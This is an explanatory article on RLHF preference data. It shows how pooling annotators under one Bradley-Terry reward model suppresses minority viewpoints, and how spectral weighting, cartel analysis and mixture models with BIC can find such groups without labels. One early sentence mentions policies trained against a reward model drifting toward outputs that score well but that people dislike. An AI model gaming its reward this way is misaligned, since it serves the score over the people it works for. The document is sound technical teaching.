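# Detecting minority viewpoints among annotators without group labels

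## Preference feedback and the hidden groups behind it

Developers often train chatbots and other AI systems by showing people two outputs, asking which is better, and adjusting the system to produce more of what people chose. These people, called annotators, disagree with each other, and some of their disagreements follow a pattern. For example, some annotators may consistently favour short answers while others favour long ones. Detecting minority viewpoints without group labels means finding such groups from the annotators' choices alone, with no record of who belongs to which. The usual training procedure treats all the choices as if one person had made them, so the trained system can fail to reflect a smaller group's preferences and still score almost as well on the standard measure of accuracy.

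### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how developers start with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and then from good answers written by people. Such answers are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there may be no single right answer. Comparing two finished answers is much easier than writing one.

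An annotator makes a comparison by choosing the better of two outputs. In an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such feedback, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, both outputs and the choice.

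From many such entries developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a score, r, for how much annotators would like that output. Nobody ever observes the scores, only the choices, so the method needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

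Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and comparisons can determine scores only relative to one another. Training searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

In the last stage, developers train the policy, the model that produces outputs, to get high scores from the reward model. They add a penalty for moving far from the starting model because the reward model has errors, and without the penalty, training tends to produce outputs that score well but that people dislike. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it has the same difficulty with mixed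 groups.

### What pooling does to a minority

The formula has no term for who is answering. As Liu and colleagues point out, developers who pool everyone's answers and fit one r assume that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Any remaining disagreement then counts as chance.

Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer A to B and 20% always prefer B. Let p be the probability of "A" that the reward model predicts. Training looks for the p that maximises

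0.8 × log p + 0.2 × log(1 − p)

and the maximum lies at p = 0.8, which corresponds to a score lead for A of ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. Now suppose instead that every annotator prefers A but picks the wrong answer one time in five. The share of "A" answers is again 80%, the expression to maximise is the same, and so is the resulting reward model: A is better, with some noise. Collecting more answers to this comparison would not help, since the two populations produce the same proportions at any sample size.

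Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A single reward model fitted to pooled answers estimates the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. With two groups, this average differs from a group's own probability by the other group's share multiplied by the gap between the two groups' probabilities. In the example, the average is off by 0.2 for the majority and by 0.8 for the minority.

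Policy training can then amplify the majority's preference. If the penalty for departing from the starting model has strength τ, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(1.39/τ), which is 4 to the power 1/τ. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A 80% of the time with τ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the odds of A over B are more than a million to one, so users will almost never see B, even though a fifth of the annotators preferred it.

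Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how the reward model changes as the groups become unequal. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators, telling one to choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand and the other to choose the response that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They then trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups and tested how often it agreed with each group's choices.

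| Ratio of the groups | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

Accuracy for the minority drops mostly between 1:1 and 2:1, where it falls below one half. From there on, a coin flip would match the minority's choices better than the reward model does. The majority gains little accuracy in return. The last column is calculated from the published figures, which give the plain mean of the two groups (it falls from 0.686 to 0.568). The column shows that a developer who tests the reward model on answers from the same mixed pool would see an accuracy of about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1, and would have no reason to suspect that the model had become worse for the minority.

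The loss carries over to the policy. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the untrained starting model on 50 prompts. By the PhD-level group's standard, the policy won 52% of the time at 1:1 and between 44% and 48% at the other ratios. By the elementary-level group's standard, it won between 55% and 58% of the time at all ratios. The test is small, and simulated annotators who all follow a one-sentence instruction are far more uniform than people. The direction of the effect follows from the algebra, but its size may well differ among real annotators.

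A minority's preferences can go unmet even when they don't conflict with the majority's. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, Chakraborty and colleagues built feedback on film reviews in which 80% of the annotators wanted positive sentiment and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short texts and didn't care about sentiment. A short, positive text would have satisfied both groups. The policy trained on a single reward model produced very positive texts that were longer than the minority wanted, while a policy trained with a separate reward model for each group produced texts that were both positive and short.

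When outputs vary along a scale, pooling annotators' preferences can also produce a compromise that suits no one. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, and pooled their choices without recording who made them. The trained model produced lukewarm coffee. When they pooled choices from a simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, the model shifted towards medium-length sentences. But when a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model correctly produced both kinds. So the failure came from fitting two annotators' choices with a formula that assumes a single annotator.

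### Noise and viewpoint groups

Here, noise means answers that follow no stable preference, such as slips, guesses and inattentive answers. A viewpoint group is a set of annotators whose answers follow the same underlying preferences, apart from random errors. A minority is a smaller viewpoint group whose preferences consistently differ from the largest group's. The 20% in the calculation above could be noise or a minority, and the pooled reward model is the same in both cases. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in experiments, where Bradley-Terry reward models failed to distinguish unanimous judgements from majority opinions among annotators who disagreed.

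Real feedback contains plenty of noise and plenty of disagreement that simple noise does not explain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of human ratings, and finds that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently, so noise is not confined to a few careless people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and traced most disagreements to factors such as underspecified tasks and response style, which simple noise does not explain. This does not show that most disagreement comes from viewpoint groups, because two people with identical tastes may read a vague request differently, and each may switch readings a week later.

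One common refinement of the Bradley-Terry model gives each annotator a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the score difference. β is high for careful annotators and near zero for careless ones. This helps the model handle noise but does little to detect minority viewpoints. As long as β is positive, the model assumes that all annotators follow one shared ranking with varying accuracy. If that ranking puts A above B, someone who consistently prefers B can only be modeled as a very unreliable annotator who prefers A.

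Random error and a minority preference differ in whether the same people dissent repeatedly. Suppose each annotator makes two comparisons between an A-like and a B-like response. If everyone prefers A but errs independently 20% of the time, 4% of annotators choose B twice and 32% choose each once. If instead 20% of annotators truly prefer B and nobody errs, 20% choose B twice and nobody gives a mixed pair. Both populations choose A in 80% of comparisons, so telling them apart requires looking at each annotator's answers together. Real annotators both err and differ in their preferences, and separating the two effects requires proper tests, which are described later.

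### Three meanings of "without labels"

The phrase "without labels" can refer to missing group labels, missing correct answers or missing annotator identifiers, and each gap has different consequences.

A group label records which group an annotator belongs to. The methods described here all work without group labels and are meant to recover something like them.

A developer could find careless annotators by using questions with a correct answer, such as the one about the South African president. Many comparisons have no such answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes mistaken labels from cases with no single correct preference, such as a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. In those cases, disagreeing with the majority is not in itself an error, and a developer can estimate an annotator's reliability only from other annotators' answers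 or from the annotator's own consistency.

An annotator identifier is a code that links all of one person's answers, without necessarily revealing anything else about them. Most methods need identifiers because, as the two-comparison example shows, there is otherwise no way to tell whether the 20% who chose B in one comparison are the same people who chose B in the next. Dumoulin and colleagues call the problem of mixed annotators open, "especially in the absence of annotator IDs". They separated the iced-coffee drinker from the hot-coffee drinker without identifiers, but their method had to be given the correct number of groups in advance, and the same approach failed on the sentences.

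Some methods also need several people to answer the same comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the share of votes each output receives, so it needs at least two annotators per comparison. Vote shares can show that people disagree on a comparison but, taken one comparison at a time, not whether the same people are in the minority each time.

Public datasets differ a good deal in what they offer. The table draws on a comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which released the Community Alignment dataset, and on the description of the MultiPref dataset in *ResponseRank* (2025). HH is an early, widely used collection of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

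| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Answers linked to annotators? | Comparisons per annotator | Annotators per prompt or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | Unknown | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 19 (median) | 1 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | Yes | About 184 (mean) | 4 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | 67 (median) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

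HH is large but nearly useless for finding groups. PRISM has annotator identifiers, but each prompt has only one annotator, so methods that directly measure how often two people agree cannot be used on it. Methods that fit several reward models at once can still use PRISM, because the reward models carry information from one prompt to another. MultiPref and parts of Community Alignment allow both approaches.

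Dataset creators seem to be releasing more detailed annotation data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for publishing each annotator's preferences, notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset first gave only mean scores and later added the individual annotations. Individual annotations show how people disagreed about one output, but linking disagreements across outputs requires a persistent identifier for each annotator.

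### Why not use demographic records?

Many datasets do not record annotators' age, country or religion. PRISM does record such attributes for its participants, who came from 75 countries. Grouping annotators by these records looks simpler than inferring groups from their answers, but the records are sensitive, and Liu and colleagues count annotator metadata among the privacy problems of RLHF.

The larger difficulty is that demographic records may predict people's preferences poorly. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using attributes such as age or location when practitioners know in advance that preferences are polarised and that these attributes predict which way a person leans, but often nobody knows this. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among chatbot responses that expressed different values,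 such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, a substantial share of people fell on each side of both value scales, so sorting these annotators by country would have put people with opposed preferences in the same group.

The same survey also gives some reason for caution about inferred groups. People's average scores formed a single hump around the middle of the scales. Distinct groups could still exist, because each person answered only 20 prompts, not all of them about these values, and averaging so few answers can blur groups together. But if preferences on such questions do vary smoothly, a method that looks for two or three viewpoint groups will divide a continuum, and the boundaries will depend partly on the method.

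## Estimating a weight for each annotator from patterns of agreement

Careful annotators who share a preference agree with each other often, while someone who guesses agrees with everyone about half the time. How often each pair agrees is therefore evidence of each person's reliability, even when nobody has the correct answers. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) presents a method based on this idea that computes one number per annotator from the answers alone. The method was meant for yes/no questions with a correct answer, put to human advisers or to classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes). A group of people who consistently want something different also affects these numbers, so the method can help find minorities.

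### From answers to covariances

Comparisons fit the yes/no format, with +1 meaning that an annotator prefers the first output and −1 that they prefer the second. For now, we assume that every comparison has a correct answer Y, also +1 or −1, which nobody has recorded.

The covariance matrix has one row and one column for each annotator. Its entry for annotators i and j is

q_ij = average of (f_i − μ_i)(f_j − μ_j) over all comparisons

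where f_i is annotator i's answer and μ_i is the average of all their answers. If both annotators pick the first output half the time, both averages are zero, and the entry is simply the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two people who agree 66% of the time have a covariance of 0.32. If their answers have nothing to do with each other, the covariance is zero.

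The method measures an annotator's reliability by balanced accuracy, π, which is the average of their accuracy when the first output is better and their accuracy when the second is better. Someone who always picks the first output has an accuracy of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so their balanced accuracy is one half, the same as a coin flipper's. Their plain accuracy would be above one half if the better output came first most of the time.

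Another quantity, b, is the probability that the first output is better minus the probability that the second is. In preference data, the developer decides which output goes first and can make b zero by shuffling the order.

### Why one list of numbers explains the matrix

For any two different annotators, Parisi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data

q_ij = (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²)

The original proof expands all the probabilities, but there is a shorter derivation. Given the correct answer Y, annotator i's expected answer is a constant plus (2π_i − 1)Y, so 2π_i − 1 measures how strongly the annotator's answer depends on the correct one. If annotators make their errors independently, their answers covary only because they all depend on Y. The covariance between annotators i and j is therefore (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²), where 1 − b² is the variance of Y.

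Take three annotators with balanced accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and let b be zero. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and multiplying them pair by pair gives this table:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | (0.64) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.32 | (0.16) | 0.08 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 | (0.04) |

Each row is a multiple of every other row, so the matrix has rank one, and every entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. A developer who has only the three covariances outside the brackets, and no correct answers, can work backwards to an annotator's accuracy. For annotator 1, 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, and the square root is 0.8, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.9.

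With more annotators there are many such calculations, and in real data they disagree slightly. Fifteen annotators give 105 covariances for only 15 unknowns. The leading eigenvector is a way of using all of them at once. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that multiplication by the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. For a rank-one matrix it is the list that generated the table, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. Here that gives 0.87, 0.44 and 0.22, with an eigenvalue of 0.84. In general, annotator i's entry v_i is proportional to 2π_i − 1, and the eigenvalue is

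λ = (1 − b²) × the sum of (2π_i − 1)² over all annotators

The entry v_i is annotator i's weight. Sorting annotators by weight ranks them by balanced accuracy. A weight near zero means the annotator does no better than guessing.

The actual covariance matrix doesn't contain the bracketed numbers on the diagonal. Each of its diagonal entries is the variance of one annotator's answers, 1 − μ_i², which includes their random errors. This variance is 1 for any annotator who picks each position equally often, whatever their accuracy. Parisi and colleagues therefore estimate the diagonal from the other entries. If every entry is a product, its logarithm is a sum, t_i + t_j, and ordinary least squares finds the values of t that fit best. The missing diagonal entry is then exp(2t_i). They leave out pairs whose covariance is close to zero, where the logarithm becomes unstable.

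Skipping this correction matters less when there are many annotators. If w is the leading eigenvector of the uncorrected matrix and v is the leading eigenvector of the true matrix, both scaled to length 1, the squared cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 − 2/λ. For 15 annotators who are each right 80% of the time, λ is 5.4 and the bound is only 0.63. For 150 such annotators, the bound is 0.96.

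Because the eigenvector has a fixed length, it ranks the annotators but does not give their accuracies. When b is zero, the eigenvalue supplies the missing scale, as in the three-person example. Estimating the accuracies is harder when b is unknown. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) addresses this problem.

### What the weights depend on

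Agreement alone cannot distinguish a crowd that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong. If the accuracies 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 are replaced with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, every value of 2π − 1 changes sign, but the products stay the same. Likewise, if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. Parisi and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance, so most weights should be positive. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey of such methods by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), mentions that the sign can also be settled by knowing just one annotator who is right more than half the time.

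The assumption of independent errors is more demanding. It requires that, given the correct answer, one annotator's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Annotators who never talk to each other may come close to meeting it, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that those who had the same training may not. If two annotators learned the same wrong rule, they will often agree, and the method will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies the method to particle physics, still describes the assumption as fundamental.

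Preference data break the assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators err more when two outputs have nearly equal scores, so their errors concentrate on the same close comparisons. The covariance matrix is still close to rank one if annotators share one set of scores but have different reliabilities β, and score differences are modest. In that case, annotator i's expected answer is roughly β_i times half the score difference, so the covariance of annotators i and j is roughly β_i × β_j times a number that is the same for every pair. The weights then rank annotators by β.

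### A vote with unequal weights

The weights can also improve the crowd's combined answer. A majority vote counts everyone equally. If the annotators' accuracies were available, the most probable answer would come from a different rule, which goes back to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979:

answer = sign of the sum over annotators of (f_i × log α_i + c_i)

Let ψ_i be the share annotator i gets right when the first output is better, and η_i the share when the second is better. Then α_i = ψ_i η_i / ((1 − ψ_i)(1 − η_i)), and c_i is a correction that vanishes when ψ_i and η_i are equal. For annotators not far from chance, log α_i is approximately 4(2π_i − 1) and c_i is approximately zero. The factor 4 is the same for everyone and doesn't affect the sign, so the rule becomes

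answer = sign of the sum over annotators of v_i × f_i

Parisi and colleagues call this the spectral meta-learner, or SML ("spectral" refers to eigenvalues). In the three-person example, the weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Annotator 1's weight exceeds the other two combined, so SML always gives annotator 1's answer, even when both of the others disagree with it. SML is right 90% of the time, compared with 83.4% for a majority vote.

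The approximation underweights very accurate annotators. Someone with 90% accuracy gets 4 times the weight of someone with 60% under SML, compared with 5.4 times under the exact rule. A perfect annotator should overrule everyone else and would have infinite weight under the exact rule, but a large enough crowd can still outvote them under SML.

Parisi and colleagues prove that SML is at least as accurate as a majority vote when all annotators but one are equally accurate and the weights are exact. For more varied crowds, their evidence is experimental. They simulated 100 classifiers answering 600 items, with balanced accuracies spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so that 40% were worse than chance. SML was clearly more accurate than a majority vote. The most accurate classifier had the largest weight in at least 80% of runs, and one of the five largest weights in over 99%.

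Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied SML to preference comparisons. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators who compared short clips of a walking robot, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. SML made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points, and the gain grew when annotators differed more in reliability. The simulated annotators followed a version of the Bradley-Terry model, so the results are also some evidence that SML still works when annotators make errors on close comparisons. To test whether a few points matter, they picked a crowd in which SML's advantage was about 4 points and trained some agents on SML labels and others on majority votes. The agents trained on SML labels earned higher rewards in all three tasks.

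Results with real people are a further reason for caution. Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates on three datasets labelled by paid online workers. An older eigenvector method related to SML did worse than a majority vote on all three: 43.0% against 34.9%, 27.8% against 21.3%, and 49.1% against 10.3%. That method needs every annotator to answer every item, which crowd workers rarely do. A version built for incomplete answers lowered the error rate on the third dataset to 9.0% but left the other two almost unchanged. The study did not test SML. In principle, SML can handle missing answers by computing each covariance from the comparisons that both annotators judged, but the estimate is very noisy when a pair shares few comparisons.

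### A second group with its own target

So far, every annotator has been trying to give the correct answer. Parisi and colleagues also consider a cartel, a group of annotators who conspire to steer the result towards answers of their own choosing. Like the truth Y, the cartel's target T assigns +1 or −1 to each item, and members try to match T instead of Y. Member j's balanced accuracy in matching T is ξ_j, and the balanced accuracy of T against Y is π_c.

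Members still make independent errors, but now around T. The covariance of two annotators then depends on where they belong:

| Pair | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Both honest | (2π_i − 1)(2π_j − 1)(1 − b²) |
| One honest, one in the cartel | (2π_i − 1)(2π_c − 1)(2ξ_j − 1)(1 − b²) |
| Both in the cartel | (2ξ_i − 1)(2ξ_j − 1)(1 − b²) |

This is their Lemma 2. Strictly, b in the last row should describe the cartel's target T rather than the truth Y, since T may favour the first output more or less often than Y does. If the outputs are shuffled, b is zero for both and the difference disappears.

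The factor 2π_c − 1 appears only when the two annotators come from different groups. A cartel member is linked to an honest annotator in two steps, from the member to T and from T to the truth, and this factor is the strength of the second step. Because of it, generating the table now takes two lists of numbers instead of one. Parisi and colleagues prove that the off-diagonal entries now fit a matrix of rank two, with two nonzero eigenvalues. They conjecture that k independent cartels would give rank k + 1.

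The cartel's weights depend on π_c. If π_c is below one half, the cartel's target contradicts the truth more often than it matches. Honest annotators and cartel members then have negative covariances, and their weights have opposite signs. At exactly one half, the target is unrelated to the truth, the covariance between the groups is zero, and cartel members get zero weight as long as the honest group has the larger eigenvalue. Above one half, the cartel's weights are positive, and as π_c approaches 1, the groups stop differing in their answers.

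At the other extreme, π_c = 0, T is the exact opposite of Y and the matrix goes back to rank one. A cartel member who matches T 80% of the time is then right about Y 20% of the time, and the covariances are the same as if there were no cartel, only some individuals with a balanced accuracy of 0.2. The negative weights still appear, but the second target can no longer be detected from the rank.

A large second eigenvalue does not prove that there is a second group. Parisi and colleagues ran 33 standard machine-learning algorithms on 17 real datasets. Where the independence assumption roughly held, the first eigenvalue made up over 80% of the total. In several datasets where the typical algorithm barely beat chance, the first two eigenvalues averaged 51.4% and 15.0% of the total. Parisi and colleagues compare this pattern to the one a cartel produces, although nobody had planted a cartel in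 these datasets.

### How much a cartel can distort the result

In the simulation with a cartel, 33 of the 100 classifiers matched a target of their own with a balanced accuracy of 0.7, and π_c was one half. The most accurate classifier still had the largest weight in at least 80% of runs, and SML was still clearly more accurate than a majority vote. Expectation-maximization, an iterative procedure for finding the most probable answers, sometimes settled on a bad solution when it started from the majority vote.

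Parisi and colleagues then varied the size of the cartel. When it made up 20% of the classifiers, SML was still almost perfect, while the majority vote was much less accurate. When the cartel became too large, every method failed.

The eigenvalue formula gives a rough estimate of where that should happen. When π_c is one half, each group has its own eigenvalue, equal to the sum of (2π_i − 1)² or (2ξ_j − 1)² over its members. An honest classifier in this simulation contributes about 0.093 on average, and a cartel member contributes 0.16. With a cartel of 20, the totals are about 7.5 for the honest group and 3.2 for the cartel. With a cartel of 33, they are 6.3 and 5.3. The cartel overtakes the honest group at about 37% of the crowd, well short of a majority, because its members are more consistent than the honest classifiers. From that point, the leading eigenvector describes the cartel and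 gives the honest majority a weight of zero.

### When the "cartel" is people who want something else

The algebra only requires that some annotators' answers follow a shared target of their own, with independent errors. People who prefer short answers satisfy this condition even if they have never met or conspired. Chhan and colleagues therefore redefine a cartel as a minority group, for example one with different goals.

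The equations stay the same, but Y now represents the larger group's target instead of a single truth. This target is the set of answers the group's members would give if they made no errors. For a majority annotator, π_i measures how faithfully they express their own group's preference, and ξ_j does the same for a minority annotator. π_c becomes the agreement between the two groups' preferences. Chhan and colleagues still use the term "ground truth", but they define it as whatever a majority of the crowd (for instance, at least 51%) has in common.

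A negative weight therefore means that someone tends to disagree with the dominant pattern, not that their answers are poor. A careful person with unusual preferences will also disagree with it. Parisi and colleagues present SML's resistance to cartels as a strength, which it is when the cartel consists of saboteurs. But when the cartel is a minority of ordinary users, the same property removes their influence from the result.

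For example, suppose 11 of 15 annotators belong to the majority and 4 to the minority, each matches their own group's target 80% of the time, and the two targets agree on 30% of comparisons (π_c = 0.3, b = 0). Then 2π − 1 and 2ξ − 1 are both 0.6, and 2π_c − 1 is −0.4. Two members of the same group have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so they agree on 68% of comparisons. Two members of different groups have a covariance of 0.6 × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.144, so they agree on 42.8%.

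By symmetry, all majority annotators have the same weight, x, and all minority annotators have the same weight, y. The 15-by-15 eigenvector problem, with the diagonal corrected to 0.36, then shrinks to two equations:

11 × 0.36x − 4 × 0.144y = λx

−11 × 0.144x + 4 × 0.36y = λy

The solutions for λ are 4.28 and 1.12. With the larger one, y is −0.558 times x. Scaling the eigenvector to length 1 gives a weight of x = 0.286 for each of the 11 majority annotators and y = −0.159 for each of the 4 minority annotators, so the two groups' weights have opposite signs. If the targets agreed on 70% of comparisons instead of 30%, the eigenvalues and the sizes of the weights would be the same, but each minority annotator's weight would be +0.159.

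(Parisi and colleagues also give closed formulas for the eigenvalues in terms of two angles, α and β. In the preprint, the formula for α leads to 4.36 and 1.04 in this example. It seems to lack a factor of 2√(1 − k₁²) in the numerator, where k₁ = 2π_c − 1. The steps of their own proof produce this factor, and with it the formulas give 4.28 and 1.12.)

These weights hold only with unlimited comparisons. With a finite number, each annotator's weight scatters around the value for their group, and assigning annotators to groups becomes a clustering problem.

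The effect on the vote follows from the binomial distribution:

| Method | Matches the majority's target | Matches the minority's target |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 15 | 93.7% | 36.1% |
| SML | 98.4% | 29.0% |

Labels that matched the majority's target perfectly would match the minority on 30% of comparisons. SML does slightly worse for the minority because it gives them negative weights, which means it treats their answers as evidence for the opposite choice. A developer who wants to serve both groups can use the weights to find the minority, but should not train a single reward model on the SML vote.

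### Size, consistency and several groups

The leading eigenvector doesn't always follow the larger group. In the example with 11 majority annotators, 4 minority annotators and 30% agreement, majority members might match their own target only 60% of the time, perhaps because they care less about the question. Each then contributes 0.04 to their group's total, which comes to 0.44, while the four consistent minority members contribute 1.44 in total. The weights become 0.08 for each majority member and −0.48 for each minority member. The signs still separate the groups, and the minority's weights are negative because most weights must be positive. But these negative weights are large enough to dominate the vote, so SML would mostly return the opposite of what these four people prefer.

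A crowd may also contain more than two groups. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) allows any number, each with its own hidden target. It looks for groups by testing where the rank-one pattern fails. In a rank-one matrix, any four different annotators i, j, k and l satisfy q_ij × q_kl = q_il × q_kj. For each pair i and j, the method adds up the violations of this equation over all choices of k and l. A high total suggests that i and j share a target.

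In the original example of 11 and 4, with everyone 80% faithful, the totals are 12.0 for two minority annotators, 3.3 for a mixed pair and 1.3 for two majority annotators. The minority stands out clearly, but two majority annotators score lower than a mixed pair even though they share a target. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the score separates same-group pairs from mixed ones under certain conditions, but their proof assumes groups of equal size and guarantees nothing for three groups or fewer. The score therefore has to be judged by examples like this one when there is one majority and one small minority, which is the case that matters most here.

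## Sorting annotators by weight with a mixture model

Annotator weights vary within each viewpoint group, so a developer has to decide whether a list of weights comes from one group or several, and which annotators belong to each.

A mixture model sets the dividing line between the majority and the minority based on the annotators' weights. The simplest alternative is to count everyone with a negative weight as a member of the minority, but this would miss the minority when the two groups agree on most comparisons, because both groups then have positive weights.

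### Fitting the bell curves

A Gaussian mixture treats the weights as draws from several bell curves (Gaussian distributions), one for each group, with no record of which weight came from which curve. Each group has three parameters: its share of the crowd, s, the mean of its weights, m, and their standard deviation, d. The height of a group's curve at weight v is proportional to

N(v) = (1/d) × exp(−(v − m)² / (2d²))

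With two groups, the probability that an annotator with weight v belongs to group 2 is

s₂ N₂(v) / (s₁ N₁(v) + s₂ N₂(v))

Calculating these probabilities requires the parameters, and estimating the parameters requires some idea of who belongs to which group. Expectation-maximization alternates between the two. It starts from a guess at the parameters and calculates everyone's membership probabilities. It then recalculates each group's share, mean and standard deviation, counting someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group as 0.7 of a member. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. No round makes the observed weights less probable under the model. The final answer can depend on the initial guess, so analysts commonly try several and keep the best fit.

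Suppose a crowd of 150 has 110 majority and 40 minority annotators, and their targets agree on 30% of comparisons. This is the earlier example of 11 and 4, enlarged tenfold. The exact weights are now 0.090 and −0.050, smaller than before because the eigenvector's length stays at 1 while the crowd grows. With some scatter, a fit might give means of 0.08 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.036 for both groups. The membership probabilities are then:

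| Annotator's weight | Probability of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.015 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 1% |

The weight 0.015 is halfway between the two means. Both curves have the same height there, so the probability that an annotator with that weight belongs to the minority equals the minority's share of the crowd. The two groups are equally likely at a weight of about 0.005, which is closer to the minority's mean because the majority is larger. The probabilities also show which assignments are doubtful. A developer might leave out an annotator with a weight of 0, or ask that person more questions, before fitting a reward model for each group.

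### Choosing the number of groups

The fit needs to be told how many groups to look for. Adding a group can only improve the best possible fit, since the extra curve can always copy an existing one, so the quality of the fit alone would favour more and more groups. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, adds a penalty for each parameter. For k groups and n annotators it is

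BIC = (3k − 1) × ln n − 2 × ln L

where L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed weights. The number of parameters is 3k − 1: k means, k standard deviations and k − 1 shares, since the last share follows from the others. The developer fits the model with one group, then two, then three, and keeps the version with the lowest BIC. (Some texts reverse the sign and look for the highest.)

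In the example with 150 annotators, going from one curve to two raises ln L by about 20, which lowers BIC by about 40. The three extra parameters add 3 × ln 150, or about 15, so BIC is about 25 lower with two curves. The developer would conclude that there are two groups.

With the same pattern in a crowd of 15, the better fit would lower BIC by only 4, while the penalty would raise it by 8. The developer would wrongly conclude that there is only one group. To detect the minority among 15 people split 11 to 4, the two means would have to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.6 here.

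BIC also treats the n weights as independent observations. Annotator weights aren't quite independent, because they all come from the same set of comparisons, so a BIC difference of a few points is weak evidence. If the weights within one group don't follow a bell curve, BIC can also favour a split that corresponds to no difference in viewpoint.

### A robot that can run or jump

Chhan and colleagues applied this combination of weights, mixture model and BIC to preference feedback in Crowd-PrefRL, a framework for training an agent. At regular intervals, everyone in the crowd compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. SML combines the answers into one label per pair, a reward model learns from the labels, and the agent trains with the reward model until the next round of comparisons.

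Chhan and colleagues tested minority detection separately from this loop. The test uses a simulated one-legged robot from Farama Foundation's *MO-Hopper*, an environment with one reward for moving forward and another for jumping high. They first trained an agent on the average of the two rewards and stopped after 25,000 steps, when it was still unskilled. They then recorded 100 runs of this agent and sampled 100 pairs of runs. Fifteen simulated users compared every pair, 11 by forward speed and 4 by height.

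The two groups' weights separated at roughly zero. Chhan and colleagues read this dividing line off a plot and did not fit a mixture model to the 15 weights.

A line near zero fits the agent's behaviour at that stage, when runs that scored well on speed tended to score slightly worse on height. If the correlation was −0.2, for example, and the scores were normally distributed, the two rewards would rank about 44% of pairs the same way. Equally careful users would then have exact weights of about 0.30 in the majority and −0.06 in the minority. The gap between the groups is large, but the minority's weights are close to zero, as the weights of people who guess would be. This test included no one who guessed, so it can't show whether the method would tell such people apart from the four users who cared about height.

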